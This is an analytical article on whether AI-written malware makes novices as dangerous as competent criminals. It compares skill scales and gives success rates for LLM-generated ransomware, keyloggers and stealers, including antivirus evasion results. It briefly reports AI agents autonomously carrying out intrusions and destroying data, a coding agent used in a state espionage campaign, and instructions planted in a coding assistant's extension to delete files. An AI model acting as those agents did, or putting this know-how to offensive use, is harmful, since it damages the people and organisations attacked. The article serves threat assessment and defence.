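# How capable AI-written malware is compared with low- and mid-level human hackers, and how to judge it

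## What AI-written malware is and what an attack needs

AI-written malware is malicious software in which a language model wrote all or most of the code, regardless of who directed the work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write both ordinary and harmful software from a description in plain English. A person who cannot program might use one to produce ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. People disagree about whether this would make that person as dangerous as a competent criminal, with views ranging from alarm to dismissal. They disagree partly because they use "AI malware" to mean several different things, and partly because some treat a program as if it were a whole attack.

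### The common kinds of malware

The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines malware as any code or program used for a malicious purpose. Four kinds come up often in the debate about AI, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the victim.

Ransomware encrypts files so that only someone with the key can read them, and the criminal demands payment for the key. Many groups also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption and rely on that threat alone. The payment method mattered as much as the code in making ransomware a working business. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces the business model to CryptoLocker, a 2013 program that combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency.

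An information stealer quietly copies passwords, saved card details, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. Many stealers then delete themselves, so the victim may notice only when money leaves an account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that stolen work passwords can also lead to a larger attack on the victim's employer.

A remote-access tool, often called a remote-access trojan, lets an attacker watch and control an infected device from a distance (Trend Micro, *Types of Malware*). A loader, or dropper, installs other malware but does little harm by itself (Riehle, *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*).

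Criminals combine these programs, usually from different suppliers. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, an announcement from an international police coalition, describes an "assembly line" in which the loader Amadey got into computers and the stealer StealC took the passwords. Microsoft linked the pair to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. Other criminals paid to use both. In June, the authorities disabled 326 servers and 142 internet domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). A novice who gets a model to write a decent stealer still lacks the other programs and the servers.

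### Four things that people call "AI malware"

In *AI Malware*, the security company Recorded Future defines AI malware as any malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI for its core development or for its behaviour while running. This definition covers two quite different things, and looser usage adds two more. Sophos, in *A double-edged bleeding edge*, separates them by how much control the AI has.

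When malware is AI-written, a model writes code and a human does the rest of the work. Sophos cites The Gentlemen, a ransomware group whose leaked chats support other signs that it used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for development. The finished program need not contain any AI, and on the victim's machine it behaves like any other malware of its kind.

Runtime-AI malware calls a language model while it runs, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The best-known case is LameHug, which attackers used against Ukrainian government targets in 2025. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely available Chinese model, to generate commands for surveying the machine and stealing data. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. LameHug is therefore poor evidence about beginners, because its probable operators were professionals before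 they had any AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike did not think the AI made LameHug meaningfully more effective.

AI agents can also carry out an intrusion. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, see the result and try again. In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig described an operation it named JADEPUFFER, in which an agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data with nobody directly steering it. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) relays Sysdig's claim that this was the first ransomware operation of its kind. An agent can also do damage without writing malware. In a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Chinese state-sponsored operators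 had the coding agent Claude Code work through about thirty targets, largely with existing open-source security tools. Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, so the campaign doesn't show the most an agent could do now.

The last kind is ordinary malware that uses an AI brand to attract victims, and it may not involve a language model at all. For example, a criminal puts up a fake download page for Claude, and visitors who want the chatbot install a backdoor instead.

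Published counts often lump all of this together. Of 38 genuine AI-related cases that Sophos sorted, 35 involved the abuse of AI products or brands, and in the other three attackers used AI as a tool. Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers a collection that deliberately included everything from AI-driven ransomware to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Collecting broadly is fine if the collector then sorts the cases, as both companies did, but quoting only the total is misleading. Sophos gives the example of an imaginary headline about a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents", which would mean nothing if the figure mixed phishing emails written by a chatbot with accidents caused by coding assistants.

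Some real attacks fall into more than one category. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the security firm Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack in which a human operator did some parts and an AI agent did others. Sophos likewise classifies parts of a breach of Mexican government agencies as AI-generated code and other parts as AI-run intrusion. It makes more sense to label each activity within an attack than to give the whole attack a single label.

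### The stages of an attack

An attack chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from choosing a target to stealing its money or data or damaging it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts real attackers' techniques by goal. The October 13, 2026 edition lists 15 goals for attacks on organisations' computer systems, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

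An extortionist working through those goals, as MITRE defines them, uses the ransomware itself late in the attack. The attacker first gathers information about possible victims and acquires the resources for the operation, then gains access to a network. The NCSC explains that most ransomware criminals take whatever opening they find, either by looking for businesses that have not installed security updates or by buying access from an access broker, a criminal who specialises in breaking into networks and selling that access.

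Once inside, the attacker has to run code, keep access, gain higher permissions, steal passwords, map the network and move from machine to machine, all while staying unnoticed or stopping the defenders' tools from working. The attacker also needs infrastructure to control the infected machines, and it has to stay up when the police or a hosting company tries to remove it. Criminals sell hosting that promises this. The attacker then collects the valuable data and copies it out. The ransomware encrypts data only after that, at the goal MITRE calls impact. Many organisations do not know that they are victims until this point.

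MITRE's list stops there, but someone still has to persuade the victim to pay and then turn the cryptocurrency into cash, which is the last step in The Record's summary of the path the NCSC describes. The NCSC calls the share of victims who pay "quite low". *Organised Cybercrime*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points to services that exist to launder the proceeds. The group behind Conti, a ransomware operation that has since closed, at one time employed between 65 and 100 people, which suggests that writing the program was not the main difficulty.

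Even with perfect malware, an attack still depends on its other stages. Suppose an attack has six independent stages and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If flawless malware made one stage certain to succeed, the probability would rise to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are invented, and real attackers can retry a failed stage or move on to another victim. But an attacker who has no way into a network will fail, however good the code for the other stages is.

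CSIS reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that a significant number of operations succeed because the attacker logs in with a stolen but valid password. This suggests that a malicious program alone may not help an attacker much. But a model that can write malware can also help with other parts of an attack. CSIS finds the effect of AI most visible early in an operation, when attackers research targets and write convincing phishing messages. A test that looks only at the malicious program would miss that help.

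### What the AI added, and whether the program works

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. It is a separate quantity from how dangerous the attacker is. Imagine that 10 novices in 100 could complete some attack with tools they can already find or buy, and that 12 in 100 could complete it with a model as well. The uplift is two in a hundred, however impressive the model's code looks. (What the novice could do anyway, the baseline, takes some care to settle.)

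Getting ransomware code from a language model may give a person who cannot program little uplift, because criminals were already renting out ransomware before models could write it. Under this arrangement, called ransomware as a service, a developer supplies the software and other criminals use it. Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, wrote in his foreword to the NCSC's paper that advanced knowledge of computing was "no longer needed" to cause havoc. A model might still spare that person the cost of renting ransomware or the need to deal with other criminals, which also counts as uplift. Greater speed is another form of uplift, and CSIS argues that AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Even a few lines of routine code could give a large uplift if they got a novice past the one stage where everyone without skill gets stuck.

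All this assumes that the program works, and its appearance is weak evidence that it does. Language models write tidy code with sensible names and confident comments, which usually take a human some skill, but the program may not run on the victim's machine, and the server it reports to may not exist. Some of the ransomware that Palo Alto Networks examined listed a payment address tied to the first block of Bitcoin's ledger, from which nobody can recover money. Its makers were demonstrating a technique, so the address was not a mistake, but the samples were not working extortion tools. In 2025 somebody slipped instructions to delete files and cloud systems into an Amazon coding assistant's extension. The incident received an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, although syntax errors had kept the code from running properly.

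A skilled person can find and repair such errors. CSIS reports that less skilled operators often cannot recognise the mistakes in a model's output, and that two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that come from templates from WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a novice with a model equals a competent criminal, but the evidence is dated. The group behind FunkLocker was compiling its builds in January 2025. In testing, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 72.4% of the time at developing working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, though Anthropic limited access to it. An agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages can also make some of the repairs that a novice cannot.

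Whether a program works also depends on what the attacker wanted, since one that is useless for collecting a ransom can still succeed at destruction. Cawley reports in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (2026) that JADEPUFFER lost the data it encrypted, which is destructive but leaves an extortionist with nothing to sell back. The NCSC describes WannaCry and NotPetya, which long predate AI agents, as disruptive attacks posing as ransomware that gave victims no way to buy a decryption key. Both damaged a wide range of organisations.

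The question about the person who cannot program has to be answered in steps. The first is to choose the human level for the comparison, because "competent criminal" covers people of very different skill. The second is to check whether the code works from start to finish for the attacker's goal. The third is to measure what the AI added, using trials that compare people with and without it and tests in which people with no hacking skill steer an agent. The fourth is to review the malware samples that security companies collect and the criminal cases they report. The last is to give the rating and state the models and dates it rests on.

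## Choosing the human level to compare with

Calling a model "as good as a low-level hacker" could mean that it writes code as well as a hobbyist, that it solves exercises set for trainees, or that somebody using it could extort money from a company. Each claim needs different evidence, and a model could satisfy one and fall well short of another. Anyone judging the comparison has to specify the human level first.

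A low-level attacker, or novice, cannot write or repair attack tools and, without AI, depends on tools made by others. A mid-level attacker can adapt known tools, fix faults and carry out a familiar kind of intrusion, but does not invent new techniques. A computing student who can fix a broken script but has never broken into a system falls between these two definitions. The published scales place such people at different levels.

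### Three published scales

RAND, an American research organisation, grades attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. It drew up the levels for a 2024 report on protecting AI companies' models from theft, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce them. Each level describes the people, time, money and equipment behind a single operation:

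- OC1 ("amateur attempts") covers operations up to what one person with some limited professional expertise in information security could do in several days, with up to $1,000 and no infrastructure set up beforehand.
- OC2 assumes one broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 and some infrastructure of the attacker's own.
- OC3 assumes ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Many well-known criminal groups work at this level.
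- OC4 and OC5 are mostly for states, with 100 people and $10 million at OC4, and 1,000 people and $1 billion at OC5.

Because RAND grades operations, the same person can appear at two levels. An experienced hacker who attacks indiscriminately is at OC1, and a capable group's operation against a low-priority target is only OC2. The OC1 description sets an upper limit on skill, so the level includes people who cannot program at all as well as hobbyists with some professional training. A claim that AI lifts people "to OC1" would therefore mean almost nothing, since everybody starts there.

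The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, grades tasks by how much skill and experience a human would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from under 9% in late 2023, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

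Those results cover models released up to October 2025 and are now out of date. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the earlier trend. By December 2026, two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, where it had planted no flaws (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

A task's difficulty level does not correspond exactly to a person's skill level, because the stages of an attack can vary in difficulty. AISI graded each stage of one simulated network separately, and 2025 models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. An apprentice will get stuck at a practitioner-level stage in the middle of an attack, even if every other stage is easy.

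The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, sorts attackers into three groups. The bottom group is less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), who have "novice cyber skills" and few resources. The middle group is organised crime groups, capable states and companies that sell to states, all of them skilled but somewhat short of resources. The top group is highly capable states. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the NCSC published in May 2025, still mentions novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists together. The latest assessment in the series, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028.

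| Scale | What it grades | Novice side of the line | Intermediate side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | One operation | OC1: limited expertise, days of work, up to $1,000 | OC2: broad capability, weeks of work, up to $10,000, own infrastructure |
| AISI | One task | Technical non-expert and apprentice (under a year's experience) | Practitioner |
| NCSC | A type of attacker | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Organised crime groups, companies selling to states, capable states |

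Where to draw the line for AISI is a judgement, because AISI does not use the word "intermediate". The line could also go below the apprentice level.

The NCSC's middle group starts much higher than RAND's OC2. A lone professional with a few weeks and $10,000 qualifies as OC2, but the NCSC's group consists of organisations, and RAND would put many of the criminal ones at OC3. The claim that "AI brings novices up to the middle tier" is therefore fairly modest on RAND's scale but extraordinary on the NCSC's. AISI's scale does not include money or time.

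OC2 and AISI's practitioner come closest to the mid-level attacker as defined above. The student with the broken script is roughly an apprentice. A reader who takes apprentice-level performance to mean that a model matches a mid-level attacker is mistaken, and could misread the danger thresholds that AI companies set for their models in the same way.

### What a single label hides

RAND puts disgruntled senior employees at OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against them costs about the same. Such an employee may have far less money and expertise than a gang, but can already open the files that the gang would have to steal. The grouping makes sense for planning defences, but it makes the level a poor guide to an attacker's hacking ability.

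At least six things are worth separating when comparing AI-written malware with human hackers, including programming skill and knowledge of networks. An attacker uses knowledge of how an organisation's computers connect, and who may log in where, to get from the first infected machine to the valuable ones. Programming skill and network knowledge do not have to improve together. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected AI to give novices moderate help with malware and other tools over the following two years, but no help with moving from machine to machine.

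Repairing failures is another separate skill, because a person can obtain a program without being able to tell why it has stopped working. Discipline in avoiding capture depends more on temperament and habit than on technical skill. An attacker with money can buy what they cannot make. A persistent attacker tries again after the first failure, and AI may affect persistence directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND trial with human participants, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI gave novices some motivation to carry on as well as some basic skills.

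Two invented people show how far the dimensions can come apart.

| Dimension | A computing student | A telephone fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Middling | None |
| Knowledge of networks | Low | Low |
| Ability to repair failures | Middling | None |
| Discipline in avoiding capture | Low | Middling |
| Money | Low | Middling |
| Persistence | Low | Middling |

Both could reasonably be called "low-level hackers", but a model that writes malware helps them in different ways. The student could have written similar malware, given time, and still does not know what to do inside a company's network. The fraudster gets the program he lacked but cannot tell whether it works. Unlike the student, he could afford to pay someone to check it. An AI agent that explains networks and repairs its own code would help them both more than the program alone, but it would not stop the student from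 boasting to friends.

The tools are also better at some things than others. In November 2026 the NCSC described attack software built around AI agents, which it had seen in a growing number of incidents since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found this software faster and more exhaustive than human attackers working without it, quick to learn from failures and cheap to run. It was also noisy, which made it easy to detect. A novice who uses it becomes much more persistent but may be even easier to detect than before. The NCSC warned that the noise could disappear if developers prioritise stealth in later versions.

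A successful break-in alone is weak evidence of the attacker's skill, because many break-ins need very little skill and skilled attackers may use the same easy methods. RAND asked experts which ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets were feasible at each level, and they judged several feasible even at OC1, including exploiting exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. These are expert opinions about one kind of target, but the NCSC's annual review provides similar evidence about more capable attackers. Even hacks linked to states often exploited flaws for which a fix was already available, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

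### What the novice could do without AI

The baseline has to include the malware that a novice could already rent or buy, and any help he could pay for.

In an invented example, a novice succeeds in 30% of attempts with a bought kit, 0% with code he writes himself and 35% with code that a model writes for him. The uplift from the model is 5 percentage points over the bought kit and 35 points over his own code. Both figures are correct, and a headline writer could use either.

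The bought kit is the right baseline for a novice who could and would have bought it. Some could not. A teenager may have no money and no idea whom to trust on a criminal forum, where a seller might simply keep the payment. Suppose that a share *p* of novices would have obtained the kit and the rest would have fallen back on their own useless code. The success rate without AI, averaged over all of them, is then 30*p* percent. If they all switch to the model, the average uplift in percentage points is

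35 − 30*p*.

This gives the 5 points when *p* = 1 and the 35 when *p* = 0. If a quarter of novices would have bought the kit, the uplift is 27.5 points. People who argue that rented malware makes AI irrelevant assume that *p* is close to 1. That assumption may hold for committed criminals, who have the contacts to get malware, but not for bored teenagers.

Prices suggest that money alone excludes few people. CSIS describes a criminal AI service, with subscriptions starting at $300, that offers malicious code and instructions for deploying it. That is well below the $1,000 budget RAND allows for an amateur, although CSIS adds that the output of such tools often contains significant errors.

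The comparison is harder if the kit the novice buys was itself made with AI, as it may have been. In 2024 the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to "anyone willing to pay", and a year later it expected skilled criminals to offer them as a service. If a model helped write the kit, the 30% already includes some of AI's effect, and the 5-point difference measures only what the novice gains by using a model himself. Measuring AI's full effect on his results would require comparing today's 35% with what he would have achieved using a kit from before language models, which might be below 30%.

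A success rate also leaves out how often the attacker tries. If the kit lets our novice make ten attempts a year, he succeeds about three times. If the model saves him enough time for twenty, he succeeds about seven times, although his chance in each attempt has risen by only 5 points. This helps explain two statements in the NCSC's November post that seem contradictory. As Martin quotes them, the tools that the AI agents use offer "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could get, yet the attack software contributes to "an uplift in capability". The typical attacker could already do each thing, but not all of them so quickly, so cheaply or for so long.

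Uplift alone does not show whether the novice now matches a more skilled attacker, because that comparison also requires the skilled attacker's success rate. If a mid-level attacker in the invented case succeeds in 60% of attempts, the novice with a model is still 25 points behind, whichever baseline is used to calculate uplift. Reporting only the 35-point uplift could leave readers believing that the gap has closed.

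CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures this as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, AI adds those it can, and the rungs still missing stand between the actor and causing harm. The same model can therefore create very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state.

### Whether AI helps novices or skilled attackers more

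On the levelling view, AI helps novices most because it gives them abilities that experienced hackers already have, which narrows the gap between the two groups. On the multiplying view, the gap grows because experienced hackers get more out of AI, since they know what to ask for and can spot a wrong answer.

The levelling view has some support from experiments. Aguirre and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 between September 2025 and January 2026. Novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and stronger models have appeared since. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, drawing on Anthropic's reports on misuse, advises companies to allow for less capable attackers who now operate above their expected technical level (*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker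 risk model*).

CrowdStrike, quoted by CSIS, gives the best-known statement of the other view, that moderately resourced attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most". Its examples are North Korea's hackers and the criminal group behind the Akira ransomware, which has hit more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to check a model's output, and CSIS argues that they previously lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI now allows. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 fits this account. An already capable operator directed every stage himself and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to do far more than he could have done alone.

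CrowdStrike's claim is partly about multiplying skill and partly about levelling it. If attackers in the middle gain the most, they pull further ahead of novices and catch up with the elite. CSIS describes the gap between mid-tier and elite attackers as narrowing. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether AI levels skill, because one is comparing novices with the middle and the other is comparing the middle with the top. Only the gap between novices and the middle matters for whether a novice can now match a competent criminal.

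The summary table in the NCSC's 2024 assessment gives novices "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits, from a low base, and the better-organised middle group only "minimal uplift". But the text below the table limits any uplift in malware development to attackers who are "already capable". Both could be true if skilled people use AI to build better tools and then sell them to novices, as the same table predicts. Novices would then have better malware but no more skill, so they would be no better able to fix it when it breaks. The assessment was a forecast for a two-year period that has now passed.

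An experiment could test the two views by giving novices and mid-level attackers the same attack, with and without AI, and comparing the gap in their success rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices succeed 10% of the time without AI and mid-level attackers 50%, a gap of 40 points. If AI raises those rates to 30% and 60%, the gap falls to 30 points and the levelling view is right for that attack. If AI raises them to 15% and 75%, the gap grows to 60 points and AI has multiplied existing skill.

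The researchers would have to decide in advance whether to measure relative or absolute gains. Suppose AI raised novices' success rate from 10% to 20% and mid-level attackers' from 40% to 60%. The novices' rate would have doubled while the mid-level attackers' rose by only half, which sounds like levelling, but the gap between them would have widened from 30 percentage points to 40. The difficulty of the attack also matters. If mid-level attackers nearly always succeed without AI, they have little room to improve, so the result will look like levelling whether or not it is. If the attack is so hard that novices fail even with AI, the test cannot detect levelling.

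Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. A rise in AI-assisted attacks, such as the one the NCSC reported in November 2026, fits both views because it could come from new attackers or from existing ones working faster. If the levelling view is right, people who had no technical background before they used AI should complete more attacks. If AI mainly multiplies skill, established groups should each have more victims, while beginners keep failing at the same stages as before.

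To check either prediction, investigators need to know what the attacker could do beforehand, which AI is making harder to establish. CSIS points out that AI makes different people's code look alike and removes the language mistakes that used to give an author away. An investigator who concludes from polished code that a professional wrote it is assuming that the polish didn't come from AI. The attacker's earlier work would be better evidence, if the police or a security company can find any. So would logs that show what he asked the model to do and what he did when its code failed.

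## Testing whether the code works from start to finish

After choosing the human skill level for comparison, an evaluator has to find out whether the code works. "Works" can mean anything from compiling to obtaining a ransom, so two people can disagree about the same program because they have different tests in mind. The evaluator can rank these tests from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
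|---|---|---|
| 1. The model produces code | The model did not refuse, and its output resembles the program requested | Whether a computer can run any of it |
| 2. The code compiles (a tool turns it into a file the computer can run) | The grammar is valid and, in some languages, the parts fit together | Whether the program starts, and whether it does anything |
| 3. The code runs | The program does not crash on at least one machine | Whether it did what the attacker wanted |
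| 4. It does the harm intended | On a test machine, files end up encrypted or passwords end up copied | Whether security software or an ordinary company's set-up would stop it |
| 5. It does so on a realistic defended machine | The program got past the defences of that day | How it would reach a victim, and what the attacker could do with the result |
| 6. The attacker gains | The whole attack succeeded | How much of the success came from AI |

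The first five rungs concern a program. The last concerns the attack as a whole, and passing it is what end-to-end success means.

### Producing, compiling and running

A model can fail the first step because it refuses the request, which doesn't show how capable it is. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) left out commercial models because they often refuse such requests. They tested eight small, freely available models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder and CodeGemma families. All eight were far weaker than the best models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026.

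The researchers wrote 120 descriptions of malicious behaviour and asked each model for a Windows and a Linux version of each, making 1,920 attempts in all. When a single model worked alone, about 30% of attempts produced an executable file. When the researchers split the work among several AI agents, 977 attempts (51%) did. The best model reached 81% and the worst 35%. Of the 943 failures, about a quarter came from malformed or incomplete code, a fifth from missing or mismatched software libraries, and 18% from parts that did not fit together. The rest failed in the final packaging or for several reasons at once.

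An executable file belongs on rung 2, and here it is weak evidence even for that rung. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system that writes code for research groups, labels every program "executed", "compiled" or "linted" because each check guarantees something different. A C++ compiler confirms that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects. A linter, which scans code for likely mistakes, can miss mismatches of this kind. Saha and Shukla's programs were in Python, which does not require a check for these mismatches before a program runs, so a faulty program can be packaged as an executable file and crash soon after it starts.

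Saha and Shukla also ran the 977 files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and every one showed behaviour belonging to at least three of MITRE's attack goals. This is good evidence for rung 3 but not enough for rung 4, because they counted malicious behaviours and did not report how many programs did what the request had asked.

Even a claim that a program ran and passed its tests needs checking. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) re-examined an earlier study of harmless programs and found that its test code for one set of problems defined the checks but never ran them. All 533 supposedly correct programs had passed, and so had 252 that were supposed to be broken. When Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the 252 did.

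### Doing the intended harm

In *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) tested their samples at rung 4, although later accounts can make the result look like rung 2. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the source code of four working test programs and had it rewrite each 100 times. They were a worm (which spreads between machines), a keylogger (which records typing), ransomware, and a "fileless" program that runs inside another program's memory. Of the 400 rewritten versions, 211 succeeded: 58 worms, 56 fileless programs, 51 pieces of ransomware and 46 keyloggers.

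Huang and colleagues counted a malware variant only if it compiled into an executable and still did what the original did. They checked that the ransomware encrypted files and that the keylogger's records reached a test server. Some variants failed because the model stopped partway or changed a fixed value that the program needed. Saha and Shukla summarise the result as 211 variants that "could be compiled into functional executables", which a reader could mistake for a compilation rate.

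The 53% reported by Huang and colleagues and the 51% reported by Saha and Shukla measure different things. The earlier study set a stricter test but a much easier task, because its model started from one of four working programs, the longest of which had 96 lines. Neither figure is a guide to current models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old.

The best recent figures come from a defensive project. Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAGen*, published in October 2026, wanted software that feeds malware false information, such as fake passwords, and they needed malware to try it on. They had models write small samples of three types, with five scenarios for each type, and counted a sample as successful if it compiled, ran and showed the expected behaviour. These are the numbers that succeeded at the first attempt:

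| Model | Keyloggers (of 5) | Information stealers (of 5) | Ransomware (of 5) | All (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | refused | refused | refused | none |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o each missed one scenario, and a minor correction fixed it. Stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since.

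The differences between the types of malware mean little, because with five scenarios per type, a single failure moves the rate by 20 points. Qwen3-Coder and Gemini finished two successes apart on the stealer tasks, but two models that each had an 80% chance on every task would finish at least that far apart more than 20% of the time. Even a score of 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

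These figures also reflect expert help. The researchers gave the models reference material about how malware behaves and a project outline to fill in, and they did not measure how well the models write malware without that help. They did make this comparison for defensive code, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 15 scenarios on the first attempt with full support and in none with a plain request. A novice's one-line request is closer to the plain request.

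Each sample also reproduced just one behaviour, the ransomware touched only dummy files, and the researchers disabled or redirected any transfer of stolen data. The test machine ran Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. The study is therefore strong evidence that current models can reach rung 4 on small, well-specified tasks, but it provides no evidence about rung 5.

### Defended machines and real attacks

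Huang and colleagues tested rung 5 for the malware they had. They put a first batch of 80 rewritten samples on Windows 11 machines, each protected by one of six well-known antivirus products. At first, none of the six caught the keyloggers. Three caught every piece of ransomware, always by detecting its behavior once it ran rather than by scanning the file. The results for one type of malware would have poorly predicted the results for another.

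A common shortcut is to submit a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with dozens of antivirus engines. Saha and Shukla did this, and no engine flagged about 46% of their 977 samples. This result isn't enough for a pass at rung 5, because VirusTotal mainly reflects how well the engines recognise a file by its contents, and a protected computer also monitors what programs do. When Saha and Shukla trained seven simple classifiers to recognise malware by its behaviour, these caught between 63% and 76% of the samples, compared with 84% to 93% of ordinary malware.

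Reports from the field can reach higher rungs than a laboratory can. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malware families with what it called novel AI capabilities. Most of them are runtime-AI malware, so they are indirect evidence about malware that a model wrote. Google gave each a status:

- PromptFlux, which was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its code, was experimental. Its developer had disabled the self-rewriting function in some versions, and Google saw no ability to compromise a victim's network or device.
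- PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, was also experimental. It came from researchers at New York University, and the security firm ESET had first mistaken it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.
- FruitShell, PromptSteal and QuietVault had all appeared in real operations. PromptSteal is Google's name for LameHug, the program used against Ukraine.

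The press drew opposite conclusions from the report. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presented it as marking the arrival of a new threat. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* stressed that some strains were ineffective for now, but repeated Google's warning that this could change. Assured Intelligence (2025) quoted the security expert Tony Gee as saying that "PromptFlux doesn't work".

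Gee was right about PromptFlux, which fails at rung 4 according to Google. But his verdict doesn't apply to all five families, because attackers had used three of them. Still, "observed in operations" means only that somebody deployed the program, not that the attacker gained anything or that the AI helped. Assured Intelligence also reported that more than half of leading scanners detected QuietVault. The evidence is also dated, since PromptFlux called Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was an old model even in 2025.

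Malware can work even when the AI feature inside it adds nothing useful. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published an example that it called "AI theater". It had examined three nearly identical samples of an information stealer that called GPT-3.5 Turbo in four places. The stealer gathered browser cookies, file lists and details of the computer, but the AI calls didn't help it. In two places, the program asked the model to name a technique, logged the answer and did nothing more with it. The extra traffic was also likely to draw a defender's attention. Yet the program's log, which had entries from November 2025, listed the AI integration as "100% OPERATIONAL".

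The stealer was also set to send stolen data to an address on the victim's own machine. The attacker would receive nothing unless somebody changed that setting, so the samples as found would have failed to reach rung 6 for a reason unrelated to AI. Unit 42 thought the samples might have been early tests or the work of someone with little skill.

The same study included a program whose AI feature did work. It queried GPT-4 on whether to install further malware on a given machine, and acted on the answer. Unit 42 could not tell whether a model had written either program, although it believes that AI lets less skilled attackers create functional malware. Few samples reach real victims. Of the 405 AI-related samples Palo Alto Networks had collected by August 2026, 12 turned up on computers running its protection software.

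### Why good stages make a poor chain

A model that writes a working keylogger 14 times out of 15 has done well at one stage of an attack. An attack with *n* independent stages, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Five stages at 80% each give

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

and five at 95% each give

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Raising the success rate at each of the five stages by 15 percentage points more than doubles the overall success rate. An attacker needs a success rate of about 87% at each stage to have an even chance of completing all five.

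An average score across stages can greatly overstate how often an attacker completes the whole attack. An attacker who succeeds 99% of the time at each of four stages and 10% of the time at the fifth has an average success rate of 81%, but completes the attack less than 10% of the time. A benchmark that reports only the average score over many hacking tasks would hide this weakness and how much the attacker would gain from help with the fifth stage.

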